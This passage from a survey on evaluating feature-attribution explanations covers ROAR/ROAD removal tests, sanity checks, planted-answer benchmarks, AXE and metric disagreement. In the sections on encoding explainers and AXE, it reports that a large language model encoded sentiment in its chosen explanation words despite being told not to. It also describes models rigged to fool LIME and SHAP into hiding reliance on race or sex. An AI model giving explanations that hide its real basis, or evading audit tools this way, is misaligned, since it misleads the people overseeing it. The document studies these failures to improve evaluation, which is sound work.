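Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Repeat for 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
3. Train a new network from random weights on each damaged training set, five times over.
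4. Measure accuracy on the matching damaged test set. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label. They ranked the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

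The large experiment covered 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on photographs of birds and food. It included two controls that do not use the network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets and at every fraction removed. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was no improvement. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps, both did far better than random.

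The three methods failed partly because of how the experiment turned signed scores into a ranking. Squaring the single maps, which makes strongly negative scores count as important, was enough to lift all three slightly above random. Hooker and colleagues also ran integrated gradients with only one reference input, a black image. Their result therefore doesn't show that gradients and integrated gradients are useless. However, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports poor results from a separate ROAR experiment on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

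### Does retraining test the right model?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy stays high, however, the removed pixels may still have mattered to the original network. Suppose the pond classifier from the first section relies entirely on water, and a faithful attribution highlights the water. ROAR removes the water from every photograph, the new network learns to recognise ducks by their heads, and accuracy stays high, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it explains one model. ROAR is therefore better suited to the biologist looking for genes than to someone auditing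 a particular network.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from where pixels were removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this extra cue, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how much it matters. If the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution highlights the object, ROAR removes it, and the new network predicts the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays perfect, so the good attribution scores badly.

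Rong and colleagues write the problem as an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the damaged image. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term would cancel the second if the mask were hard to make out in the damaged image. But when every missing pixel has the same colour, the mask is obvious and the third term is zero.

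The second term was very large. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network on the masks alone, and its accuracy came close to 80%, compared with 85% for full images. This may explain part of Hooker and colleagues' most striking result. A random mask contains no information about the class, so it could not have raised the random control's accuracy, but masks from any method that used the network could have raised that method's accuracy.

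ROAD ("remove and debias"), a test proposed by Rong and colleagues, fills in removed pixels so that the gaps are hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, a computer can find the values quickly by solving a system of linear equations. A little added noise makes the filling harder to detect. With this method, the original network and retrained networks ranked eight attribution methods in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when removed pixels were filled with a constant colour. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which reduced the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. This also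 removes the objection about testing the wrong model, at least for small photographs in which neighbouring pixels are nearly alike. Missing words and chemical bonds can't be filled in the same way because they have no comparable average of their neighbours.

### Blurry maps score better

ROAD doesn't solve every problem with masks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random ways of deleting half of each bird photograph. A retrained network still classified 71% of the birds correctly when random single pixels were missing, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same total area was missing. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels, while a large hole can cover the bird's head. ROAR therefore ranks the rectangle far above the scattered pixels, even though neither mask contains any information about a model.

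It should then be possible to improve an attribution method's score by blurring its maps. Song and colleagues tested two simple filters on nine kinds of map, with three datasets and three fractions of features removed. One filter improved the ROAR score in 74 of the 81 comparisons and the other in 76. For ROAD, the counts were 76 and 78, though many of the differences on both scores were small. But by the data processing inequality, a filter whose only input is the map can't add information about the model.

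They also construct a case in which the score improves while all such information disappears. An image has two pixels, each set by an independent coin flip, and the label equals the first. The attribution highlights the first or the second pixel, depending on the model. If a map that always highlights the first pixel replaces this attribution, ROAR removes that pixel every time and accuracy falls to chance, which is the best possible score, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

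The filter experiment is weaker evidence than the random rectangle, because some of the blurred maps may really have been better explanations. Blurring adds no information, but neither does averaging a noisy measurement, and averaging can bring the measurement closer to the truth. The random rectangle had nothing in it to improve. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its ROAR score. In their data, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

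Zheng and colleagues try to get the benefit of retraining without training a new network for each attribution method. They fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with randomly deleted features, so it learns to handle missing features but can't learn the pattern of deletions typical of any method. During the test, they delete a random sample of the highlighted features, never more than the fraction deleted in fine-tuning.

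The F-Fidelity paper checked the evaluation metrics themselves by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the maps of an established method. The noisier maps should score worse. For maps from Grad-CAM, a version of class activation mapping that weights the grid by gradients, ROAR ordered the noise levels on CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards, with a rank correlation of 0.99 where −1 would be correct. Ordinary fidelity-plus got 0.81, and the paper's own metric, F-Fidelity, got −0.60. On a set of film-review sentences, ordinary fidelity produced the right order, so damaged inputs may be a smaller problem for text classifiers than for image classifiers.

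The fine-tuned copy used in F-Fidelity is closer to the original model but still differs from it. Fine-tuning removes random pixels across the whole image, while the test removes pixels clustered where the explanation points, so the number of missing pixels matches but the pattern doesn't. Even if a test can distinguish a map from a noisier version of itself, it may still rank two different methods incorrectly. It is also unclear why noise helped Grad-CAM under ROAR, given that Song and colleagues found that smoother maps usually do better.

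### Randomising the model

An attribution that stays the same whatever the model has learned can't be explaining the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests for this. The first compares a trained network's map with the maps produced as its weights are replaced with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so the map should change. The second compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised those labels. Similarity is measured with rank correlation and standard image-similarity metrics.

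Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM barely changed when the upper layers were random. Integrated gradients gave an ambiguous result, because its maps still showed the outline of the object. The method multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the reference input, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People who judge maps by eye can easily mistake such an outline for an explanation.

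Later work questioned how much a failed check proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the original tasks confound the result. If every image shows one object on an empty background, the maps of two very different networks may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. Results on their own simple tasks suggested that some of the earlier conclusions were artefacts of the images. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder and colleagues (2023) add that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Parts of the network that responded strongly to the image still do and will probably still dominate the output, so even a perfectly faithful map should change only to a limited extent.

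Passing a randomisation check proves even less than failing one. Binder and colleagues show that maps of unrelated pixel values easily get high scores, because two such maps never resemble each other. The checks can expose a method that ignores the upper half of a network, as they did with guided backpropagation, but they are a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass.

### Explainers that encode the answer

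The leak through ROAR's masks is accidental, but an explainer that learns from data can learn to exploit such a leak. Suppose researchers train two networks together to predict the sentiment of film reviews. The first selects a single word from each review, and the second predicts the sentiment from that word alone. The first network can learn to select "the" from positive reviews and "was" from negative ones, and the second can learn this code. The selected word then predicts the sentiment accurately but doesn't explain it, because the first network used other words in the review to determine the sentiment.

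DeYoung and colleagues describe systems of this kind, which select words and pass only those to a classifier, as faithful by construction. They are faithful in the sense that the classifier saw only the word "the", but that word doesn't tell a reader why the system judged the review positive. Jethani and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that popular explainers trained in this way can encode predictions in their selections. Sufficiency scores can't detect this problem if they are computed with the classifier that learned the code.

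One proposal is to score the selected features with a separate classifier, EVAL-X, trained to predict the label from randomly chosen subsets of the features. In its training data, "the" is as likely to come from a negative review as from a positive one, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code in which selecting "the" signals a particular label. An explanation that consists of "the" therefore scores poorly. F-Fidelity's random fine-tuning offers similar protection.

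Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, give a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes if you can learn more about the label from which features the explainer selected than from the values of those features. For example, an explainer can reveal a review's sentiment by selecting the word "the", even though the word itself is almost uninformative. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give its best score to an encoding explanation. EVAL-X gives its best score only to explanations that don't encode, but it may still rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one when both are imperfect. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for estimated encoding. Using it, they found that a large language model encoded when asked to select the words behind a review's sentiment, even though they had instructed it not to.

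Plain gradients cannot learn a code because they have no training stage. The risk of learning one is greatest for learned masks and inherently interpretable models, and it grows if somebody tunes them against the score used in the final report.

### AXE: recovering the prediction from real data

Rawal and colleagues propose a score, AXE, that never damages an input. For each data point $x_i$, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar points in the dataset and let the model's predictions for them vote. The score is the share of points for which the vote $\hat{y}_i$ matches the model's prediction:

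$$\mathrm{AXE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)\right)$$

Their illustration has four clusters of points, centred at $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and a model that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for a point at $(2,2)$ names the first feature, the point's neighbours on that feature have values near 2, and all have prediction 1. If it names the second feature, the neighbours come from two clusters, and half have prediction 1 and half have 0. The neighbours' predictions therefore distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. A perturbation test gives both explanations a score of zero until the perturbations are large enough to push the first feature below zero, and by then many of the perturbed points lie where there are no data.

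They then tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. These models base their predictions on a protected feature such as race or sex but behave differently on the artificial points that LIME or SHAP generates, so those methods report a harmless feature as the important one. In ten comparisons on credit and criminal-justice data, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones. A score based on perturbing the important features failed to do so in three comparisons, and one based on perturbing the unimportant features failed in seven. Both scores perturb inputs much as LIME does, so a model that fools LIME can fool them too.

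AXE avoids damaged inputs, but it still has two of the other faults. It measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that without influencing the output. If two columns of a table are identical and the model uses only the first, AXE gives an explanation that names the second the same score as one that names the first. The observational Shapley values from the first section share this property, and they assigned importance to body mass index in a model trained without it.

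AXE is also vulnerable to encoding, because the explanation determines which features the neighbours must share. Suppose a table contains ten columns of pure noise and the model predicts 0 and 1 equally often. For any point, the neighbours' vote based on one noise column matches the model's prediction about half the time. A dishonest explainer can try all ten columns and name one whose vote matches. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, so the explainer gets a nearly perfect AXE score by naming only noise. By comparison, the true explanations in the deception experiment scored between 0.955 and 1.

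The published AXE algorithm also needs an added step that leaves each point out of its own neighbourhood. Without it, when $k=1$ and no values repeat, every point is its own nearest neighbour and every explanation scores 1. Rawal and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data. Two photographs that agree on a few hundred selected pixels may have nothing else in common, so the neighbours' predictions would be of little use in judging the explanation.

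## Benchmarks with planted or human-annotated answers

Researchers can also test attribution methods on tasks where they know the answer beforehand. They either plant the answer in artificial data or ask people to mark it on real data.

### Planted shapes: XAI-Tris

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. In most of their tasks, one class contains a T and the other an L. Leaving out some rescaling, they made each image as a weighted sum:

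$$x = \alpha\,(H a) + (1-\alpha)\,(G\eta)$$

Here $a$ is 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere, $H$ slightly blurs the shape's edges, and $\eta$ is random noise. $G$ either leaves the noise alone or smooths it, so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The number $\alpha$ sets how visible the shape is, and they chose it so that trained models classified at least 80% of test images correctly. There are four tasks:

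- Linear: the T is always near the top left and the L near the bottom right, so a weighted sum of pixels can separate the classes.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shape scales the noise instead of adding to it.
- Rigid: the shape can be anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs match, so neither shape predicts it alone.

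The correct explanation is the set of pixels in the shape. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes all the pixels where either shape can appear, because an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

Clark and colleagues made 40,000 images for each combination of task and background, using plain noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs as backgrounds. They applied sixteen attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, to linear models and two kinds of neural network. Four controls didn't use the model: two edge filters, random scores, and the image itself. Their measures included the share of the total attribution that falls on the correct pixels and how far the attribution would have to move to match them.

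No method did best in every setting. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which only marks edges, beat nearly all sixteen methods on the rigid and XOR tasks. In some settings, many methods did not do significantly better than random scores. LIME often produced maps that made no sense, although it did better on a smaller version of the images. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to handle correlated backgrounds, did best on XOR but worse when the shapes moved.

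The rigid task somewhat favored the edge filter, because the shapes had to be very visible before the networks reached 80% accuracy. The low scores with smoothed noise are also hard to interpret, because a network can rely on background pixels that have no association with the class. Suppose a shape pixel has the value $s + n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise, and a background pixel next to it has the value $n$. A network can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second pixel from the first. Statisticians call a feature like this background pixel a suppressor variable.

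Clark and colleagues define importance by association with the label, so they count any credit given to a suppressor as an error. But a faithful attribution has to credit a suppressor if the network uses it. Their benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds the shapes, and a method can score lower for correctly crediting suppressors that the network used to find them.

### When the network learns another rule

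A network may also ignore the planted feature. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) raised this objection for graph neural networks. Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B. A network can learn to detect B and use a constant, called a bias term, to answer "A" whenever B is missing. It then classifies every graph correctly without using motif A. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes the argument and notes that no explainer can find A in such a network. A benchmark that treats A as the correct explanation therefore gives a faithful explainer a bad score.

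Faber and colleagues also warned of the opposite error, in which an explainer scores well without examining how the network makes its predictions. If the planted answer is the nodes closest to the one being classified, an explainer that always picks the nearest nodes will score highly. *Zorro* (2021) reports that on a dataset with planted house motifs, gradient-based methods scored at or near the top even when the network was untrained.

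Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found what looks like a real example of the first error on BA-2Motifs, the dataset with planted houses and rings. A house has one more edge than a ring, so nodes have 2.08 connections on average in the house graphs and exactly 2 in the ring graphs. A network can classify every graph correctly from this average without recognising either motif.

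They trained three kinds of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then computed explanation AUC against two sets of labels. The first was the planted motif. The second was the set of nodes with more than three connections, which raise the average. The results for two of the networks were:

| Network | Attribution method | AUC, motif labels | AUC, connection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism network | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
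| Graph isomorphism network | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Graph echo state network | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Graph echo state network | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Both methods probably showed correctly that the echo state network counts connections, but someone with only the motif labels would conclude that they work worse on that network.

The evidence is indirect, because Fontanesi and colleagues used the explanations themselves to infer what the network had learned. They also suspect that integrated gradients favours well-connected nodes on these datasets whatever the rule, since the nodes have no informative features. A more direct test would be to add an edge elsewhere in a ring graph and see whether the prediction changes to "house".

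### Making the planted answer safer

One remedy is to remove rival cues from the data. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces ShapeGGen, a graph generator designed to avoid redundant and trivial explanations. The designer still has to think of every rival cue, including parts of the planted feature. For example, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle within a house motif predicts the class about as well as the whole house. It suggests searching for the smallest motif that the particular trained network needs to predict the class and using that motif as the correct explanation, which takes extra work.

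Another remedy is to plant parts that researchers can remove cleanly, and then measure how the trained network reacts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with separate beaks, wings and other parts. A bird without wings can be drawn from scratch, so there is no hole to fill. The true importance of part $S_j$ is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $f$ is the network's output. They extend the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series. This label stays correct when the network relies on an unexpected part, but like comprehensiveness it can miss redundancy. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify the species, both get an importance of zero. Some explainers also compute importance by removing one part at a time, so the definition gives them an advantage.

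Researchers can also test an explainer on a model simple enough to interpret directly. In a logistic regression, for example, a feature's contribution can be defined as its weight times its value. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that errors can then be traced to the explainer, because the correct answer comes from the model rather than the data. But each class of model needs its own definition of contribution, and a deep network has no weights that can be read this way.

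### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, went further and set a neural network's weights by hand. Their network names the most common colour among several patches on a dark background. It first has to recognise exact colour values, which it does with combinations of ReLU. For whole numbers $x$, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

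is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. So $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>4}(x) - I_{>5}(x))$ is 1 only when $x = 5$. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values, identify a colour, and later layers count its pixels. Every pixel of the colour in question therefore counts equally in its favour, and pixels of the other patch colours count against it.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, identified the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation identified many of the pixels that counted in favour of a colour but none that counted against it. Integrated gradients became much more precise when the reference input had the true background colour (20, 20, 20) instead of black (0, 0, 0). The two colours look almost the same, and a user with a trained network wouldn't know which was right.

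Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check removal tests. They made a second version that responds unpredictably to colours outside the dataset, as a trained network might respond to a damaged photograph. They compared each removal test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answer. The rank correlation for the deletion test was 0.61 with the original network and 0.47 with the unpredictable one. For the insertion test, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

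*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of small hand-built networks, each with one kind of behaviour, and compares them to the unit tests that programmers write for software. In one test, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class. The final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities and cancels any amount they all share, so these features have no effect on the probabilities and should get no credit.

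Six of the seven methods tested had an error of 0.000. The seventh, DeepLIFT, had an average error of 62.9 in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a reference input. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the scores before softmax and then normalising the result. Captum normalised when explaining the probabilities but not when explaining the scores. When Lee and colleagues followed the paper, the error fell to 0.000. On networks trained for the same task, Captum's version had an error of 0.002, so a benchmark of trained networks could easily have missed the problem.

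A failure on a hand-built network is clear evidence against a method or its code, because the failure can't be due to the network learning the wrong rule. A success is weaker evidence for the method, because it shows only that the method can handle one behaviour in one network, and a trained network might do the same job differently.

### What human marks measure

People can mark what they think is important in real photographs and text. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had ten people annotate each of 1,100 photographs and 400 documents. The annotators drew around the areas of each photograph that best explained the object, and selected the words in film reviews that explained the sentiment. Combining the ten annotations gives a graded map, in which an animal's face often counts for more than its body, whereas an ordinary outline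 of the object treats every pixel inside it equally.

Mohseni and colleagues then used both kinds of label to score Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They also asked 200 other people to rate from 1 to 10 how well each map explained the animal. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with scores from the graded maps and 0.27 with scores from the outlines, so the graded maps better reflect what people consider a good explanation, though still not very closely. Raters marked maps down more for missing part of the animal than for highlighting background. They also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference that the label-based scores didn't account for.

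All of this concerns plausibility, as Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge. Their processing even removed any marks outside the object's outline.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much the score depends on the model. They trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays. They then fine-tuned one copy so that its Grad-CAM maps fell inside areas marked by radiologists, and another so that they fell outside. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the results on separate images were:

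| Network | Prediction AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned towards the marked areas | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned away from them | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The explainer was the same each time, and the networks predicted about equally well, so a hospital without marked X-rays couldn't use prediction accuracy to find the network with a hit rate of 0.58. The higher hit rate doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are more faithful. Fine-tuning may have changed what the network relies on, or only what Grad-CAM shows.

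User studies can ask people to predict what the model will do with a new input instead of relying on marked areas. The model's actual output is the correct answer, and a comparison group without explanations shows how well people can guess from the input alone. Mohseni and colleagues describe a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heatmaps gave participants new information, but participants still largely couldn't predict the model's behaviour. This finding is more useful than a high rating from participants would be. Other experiments they cite found that misleading explanations made people accept wrong predictions and increased trust among experts in law and criminal justice.

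### Do rankings carry over to real data?

Our chemist could generate artificial molecules with planted toxic groups and tune an explainer on them. This requires no labels from elsewhere, because anyone can generate such data. But the explainer that does best on the artificial molecules may not do well on real ones.

Rankings can change even between a hand-built and a trained network for the same task. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, some features cancel the effect of others. The average errors, where lower is better, include:

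| Method | Hand-built network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did much worse than LIME on the hand-built network but much better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network pushes gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the behaviour over many neurons. The labels for the trained networks are less certain because those networks hadn't learned the task perfectly. Shapley value sampling did well on both, and its small deficit on the trained networks is within the variation between trials.

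In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing transfer to real data. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, draws features from known distributions, so it can compute exact Shapley values and exact versions of several removal scores. One dataset is purely artificial, and another imitates a real dataset on wine quality. For the imitation, they generated features with the same correlations as the real ones and set each quality score from the most similar real wines.

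Their published averages allow a comparison of how six attribution methods rank on the two datasets. The rank correlation depends heavily on the score:

| Score | Rank correlation between datasets |
|---|---|
| Agreement with exact Shapley values | 0.94 |
| Faithfulness (agreement with the effect of removing each feature) | 0.89 |
| Infidelity | 0.33 |
| ROAR | 0.03 |
| Monotonicity (whether features ranked in order have steadily changing effects) | −0.26 |

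SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features, ranked first under ROAR on the artificial data and last on the imitation wine data, where it did worse than random scores. These correlations are rough because they rest on six methods, and some of the differences between methods are tiny. The model also changed from a neural network to a decision tree, so the change in data may not have caused all the reversals. Liu and colleagues found that explanations for the same real wines were similar whether the models were trained on imitation or real wines. This supports using the imitation data, but it doesn't establish which method explains the real wines best.

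Testing directly whether attribution methods rank the same on artificial and real data would require correct explanations for the real data. The same test is easier for prediction models. *GraphUniverse* (2025) compares how graph models rank on artificial and real data. The rankings agreed strongly when the artificial graphs came from its own generator, but poorly when they came from an older one, GraphWorld, for which some correlations were negative. If explainers behave similarly, how well a planted benchmark predicts their ranking on real data may depend on how its designers generated the data.

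Users can check whether the artificial features resemble the real ones. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes an explainer that was trained on artificial tables and performed less consistently on real ones. The average correlation between features was 0.14 in the artificial tables and 0.27 in eleven real datasets, and the real features were much more skewed. Differences in correlation can matter a lot. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, LIME's faithfulness score fell by as much as 90% when features became almost perfectly correlated.

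The chemist therefore gains more from tuning on planted molecules when an explainer's quality on them correlates more closely with its quality on the real molecules. Even if the correlation is near zero, the chemist can use the planted molecules to reject an explainer that fails on a network known to use the planted groups.

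## Whether label-free scores agree and can be used to choose a method

The chemist could also run several explainers on the real molecules, score each with a removal test and keep the one with the best score. How much this helps depends on $r$, introduced in the second section as the correlation between a selection criterion and the true quality of the explanations.

Nobody can measure $r$ without labels. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that researchers can compare a model's predictions with known answers but can't do the same for its explanations, so they can't verify a score computed from those explanations either. They can still check whether the score is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results under similar conditions. As *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes, a valid score has to be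 reliable, but a reliable score may consistently measure the wrong thing.

MetaQuantus, a framework from Hedström and colleagues, checks a score in two ways. Small changes to the input or the network that don't change the predicted class should barely affect the score, and disruptive changes should affect it a lot. A score that only measured the smoothness of an attribution map might pass both checks, since a slightly altered photograph gives a similar map and a randomised network may give a noisier one. The checks can therefore rule out bad scores, but passing them doesn't show that a score is good.

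### How often the scores agree

In one example, Hedström and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a network that classifies digits pasted onto photographs. Plain gradients ranked first under one faithfulness score and last under another.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied such conflicts on one network trained on CIFAR-10. They used three scores to compare four attribution methods and a Sobel edge filter, which doesn't use the network. Two scores measure the average drop in the predicted probability as pixels are replaced, starting with either the most or the least important. The third correlates each pixel's attribution with the change in probability when only that pixel is replaced. They replaced pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

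Which method scored best depended on these details. When the most important pixels were deleted first, gradient times input scored best if the mean colour replaced them, and SHAP scored best if random colours did. When the least important pixels were deleted first, both methods did worse than deleting pixels at random, and the edge filter was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, so replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. SHAP and gradient times input also give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the test deleted those pixels first. On the 1,600 images where the network was least confident, these two methods did beat random deletion.

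They also measured whether different images produce the same ranking of methods, using Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. This is a serious problem for a doctor judging whether the map of one scan is any good. It matters less to someone choosing one method for a whole dataset, because an average over 10,000 images is precise even when single images disagree. But using more images doesn't help determine which removal order to use.

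A later, broader study, *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024), compared scores on 256 images from each of eight datasets. Another, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues), used only the two removal orders but tested six networks. It counted rank correlations above 0.8 as strong.

| Study | Attribution methods | Scores | Datasets | Rank correlations |
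|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | 4 and an edge filter | 3 | 1 | −0.22 to 0.77 between scores |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 17 | 14 | 8 | Mostly low between scores; 0.54 to 0.92 between versions of one score with different fillings |
| Duan and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 4 | Strong in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and 0 of 9 between removal orders |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Duan and colleagues correlated rankings of methods, while the other two studies correlated the scores of individual images. The 0.77 in the first row is also less favorable than it looks, because it compares the two removal orders on SHAP maps, and a large drop is good in one test and bad in the other. If Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw drops, as their definitions suggest, the value probably means that some images lose confidence whichever pixels are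 removed. Gevaert and colleagues, who removed at most 15% of the pixels, found strong negative correlations between the two orders and concluded that one of them is enough. The rankings in the other two studies don't support that conclusion.

Results on one dataset do not reliably predict results on another. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, which is related to DeepLIFT but needs more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images under most scores. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most images under almost all scores. The outcome of the randomisation check also depended on the dataset. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, passed the check on MNIST but failed it on other datasets.

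ROAD, the test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, didn't solve this problem. Duan and colleagues applied it to four combinations of dataset, network and removal order, and none of the resulting rankings correlated strongly with each other. Only the checkpoint made little difference to the ranking. In one example training run, the ranking of methods after 100 of 200 passes through the data was almost the same as at the end. Someone could therefore compare methods on a partly trained network, although this doesn't help with choosing the checkpoint itself.

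### Why exact scores can still disagree

Better measurement might be expected to remove these conflicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement would remain. They write faithfulness scores in one common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

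Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the predicted class. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, $\ell$ rates the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings. For comprehensiveness, the only altered input is the text without the selected words, and the rating is the drop in the score. For infidelity, the altered inputs are random perturbations, the rating is the negative squared error, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the average.

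Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published criteria in this form, each with its original ranking of explanations intact. They fall into three groups:

| What a good explanation has to do | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Predict or track changes in the model's score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Pick features whose disturbance changes the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
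| Pick features that support the score alone, or leave out only features that hardly affect it | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

ROAR doesn't fit the form because it retrains the model.

To prove that the criteria can conflict, they construct a model with four features, each present or absent. Its output, rescaled to probabilities, is 1.00 with all four features, 0.35 with only features 2 and 3, 0.30 with only 3 and 4, 0.25 with only 1 and 4, and 0.05 with only 1 and 2.

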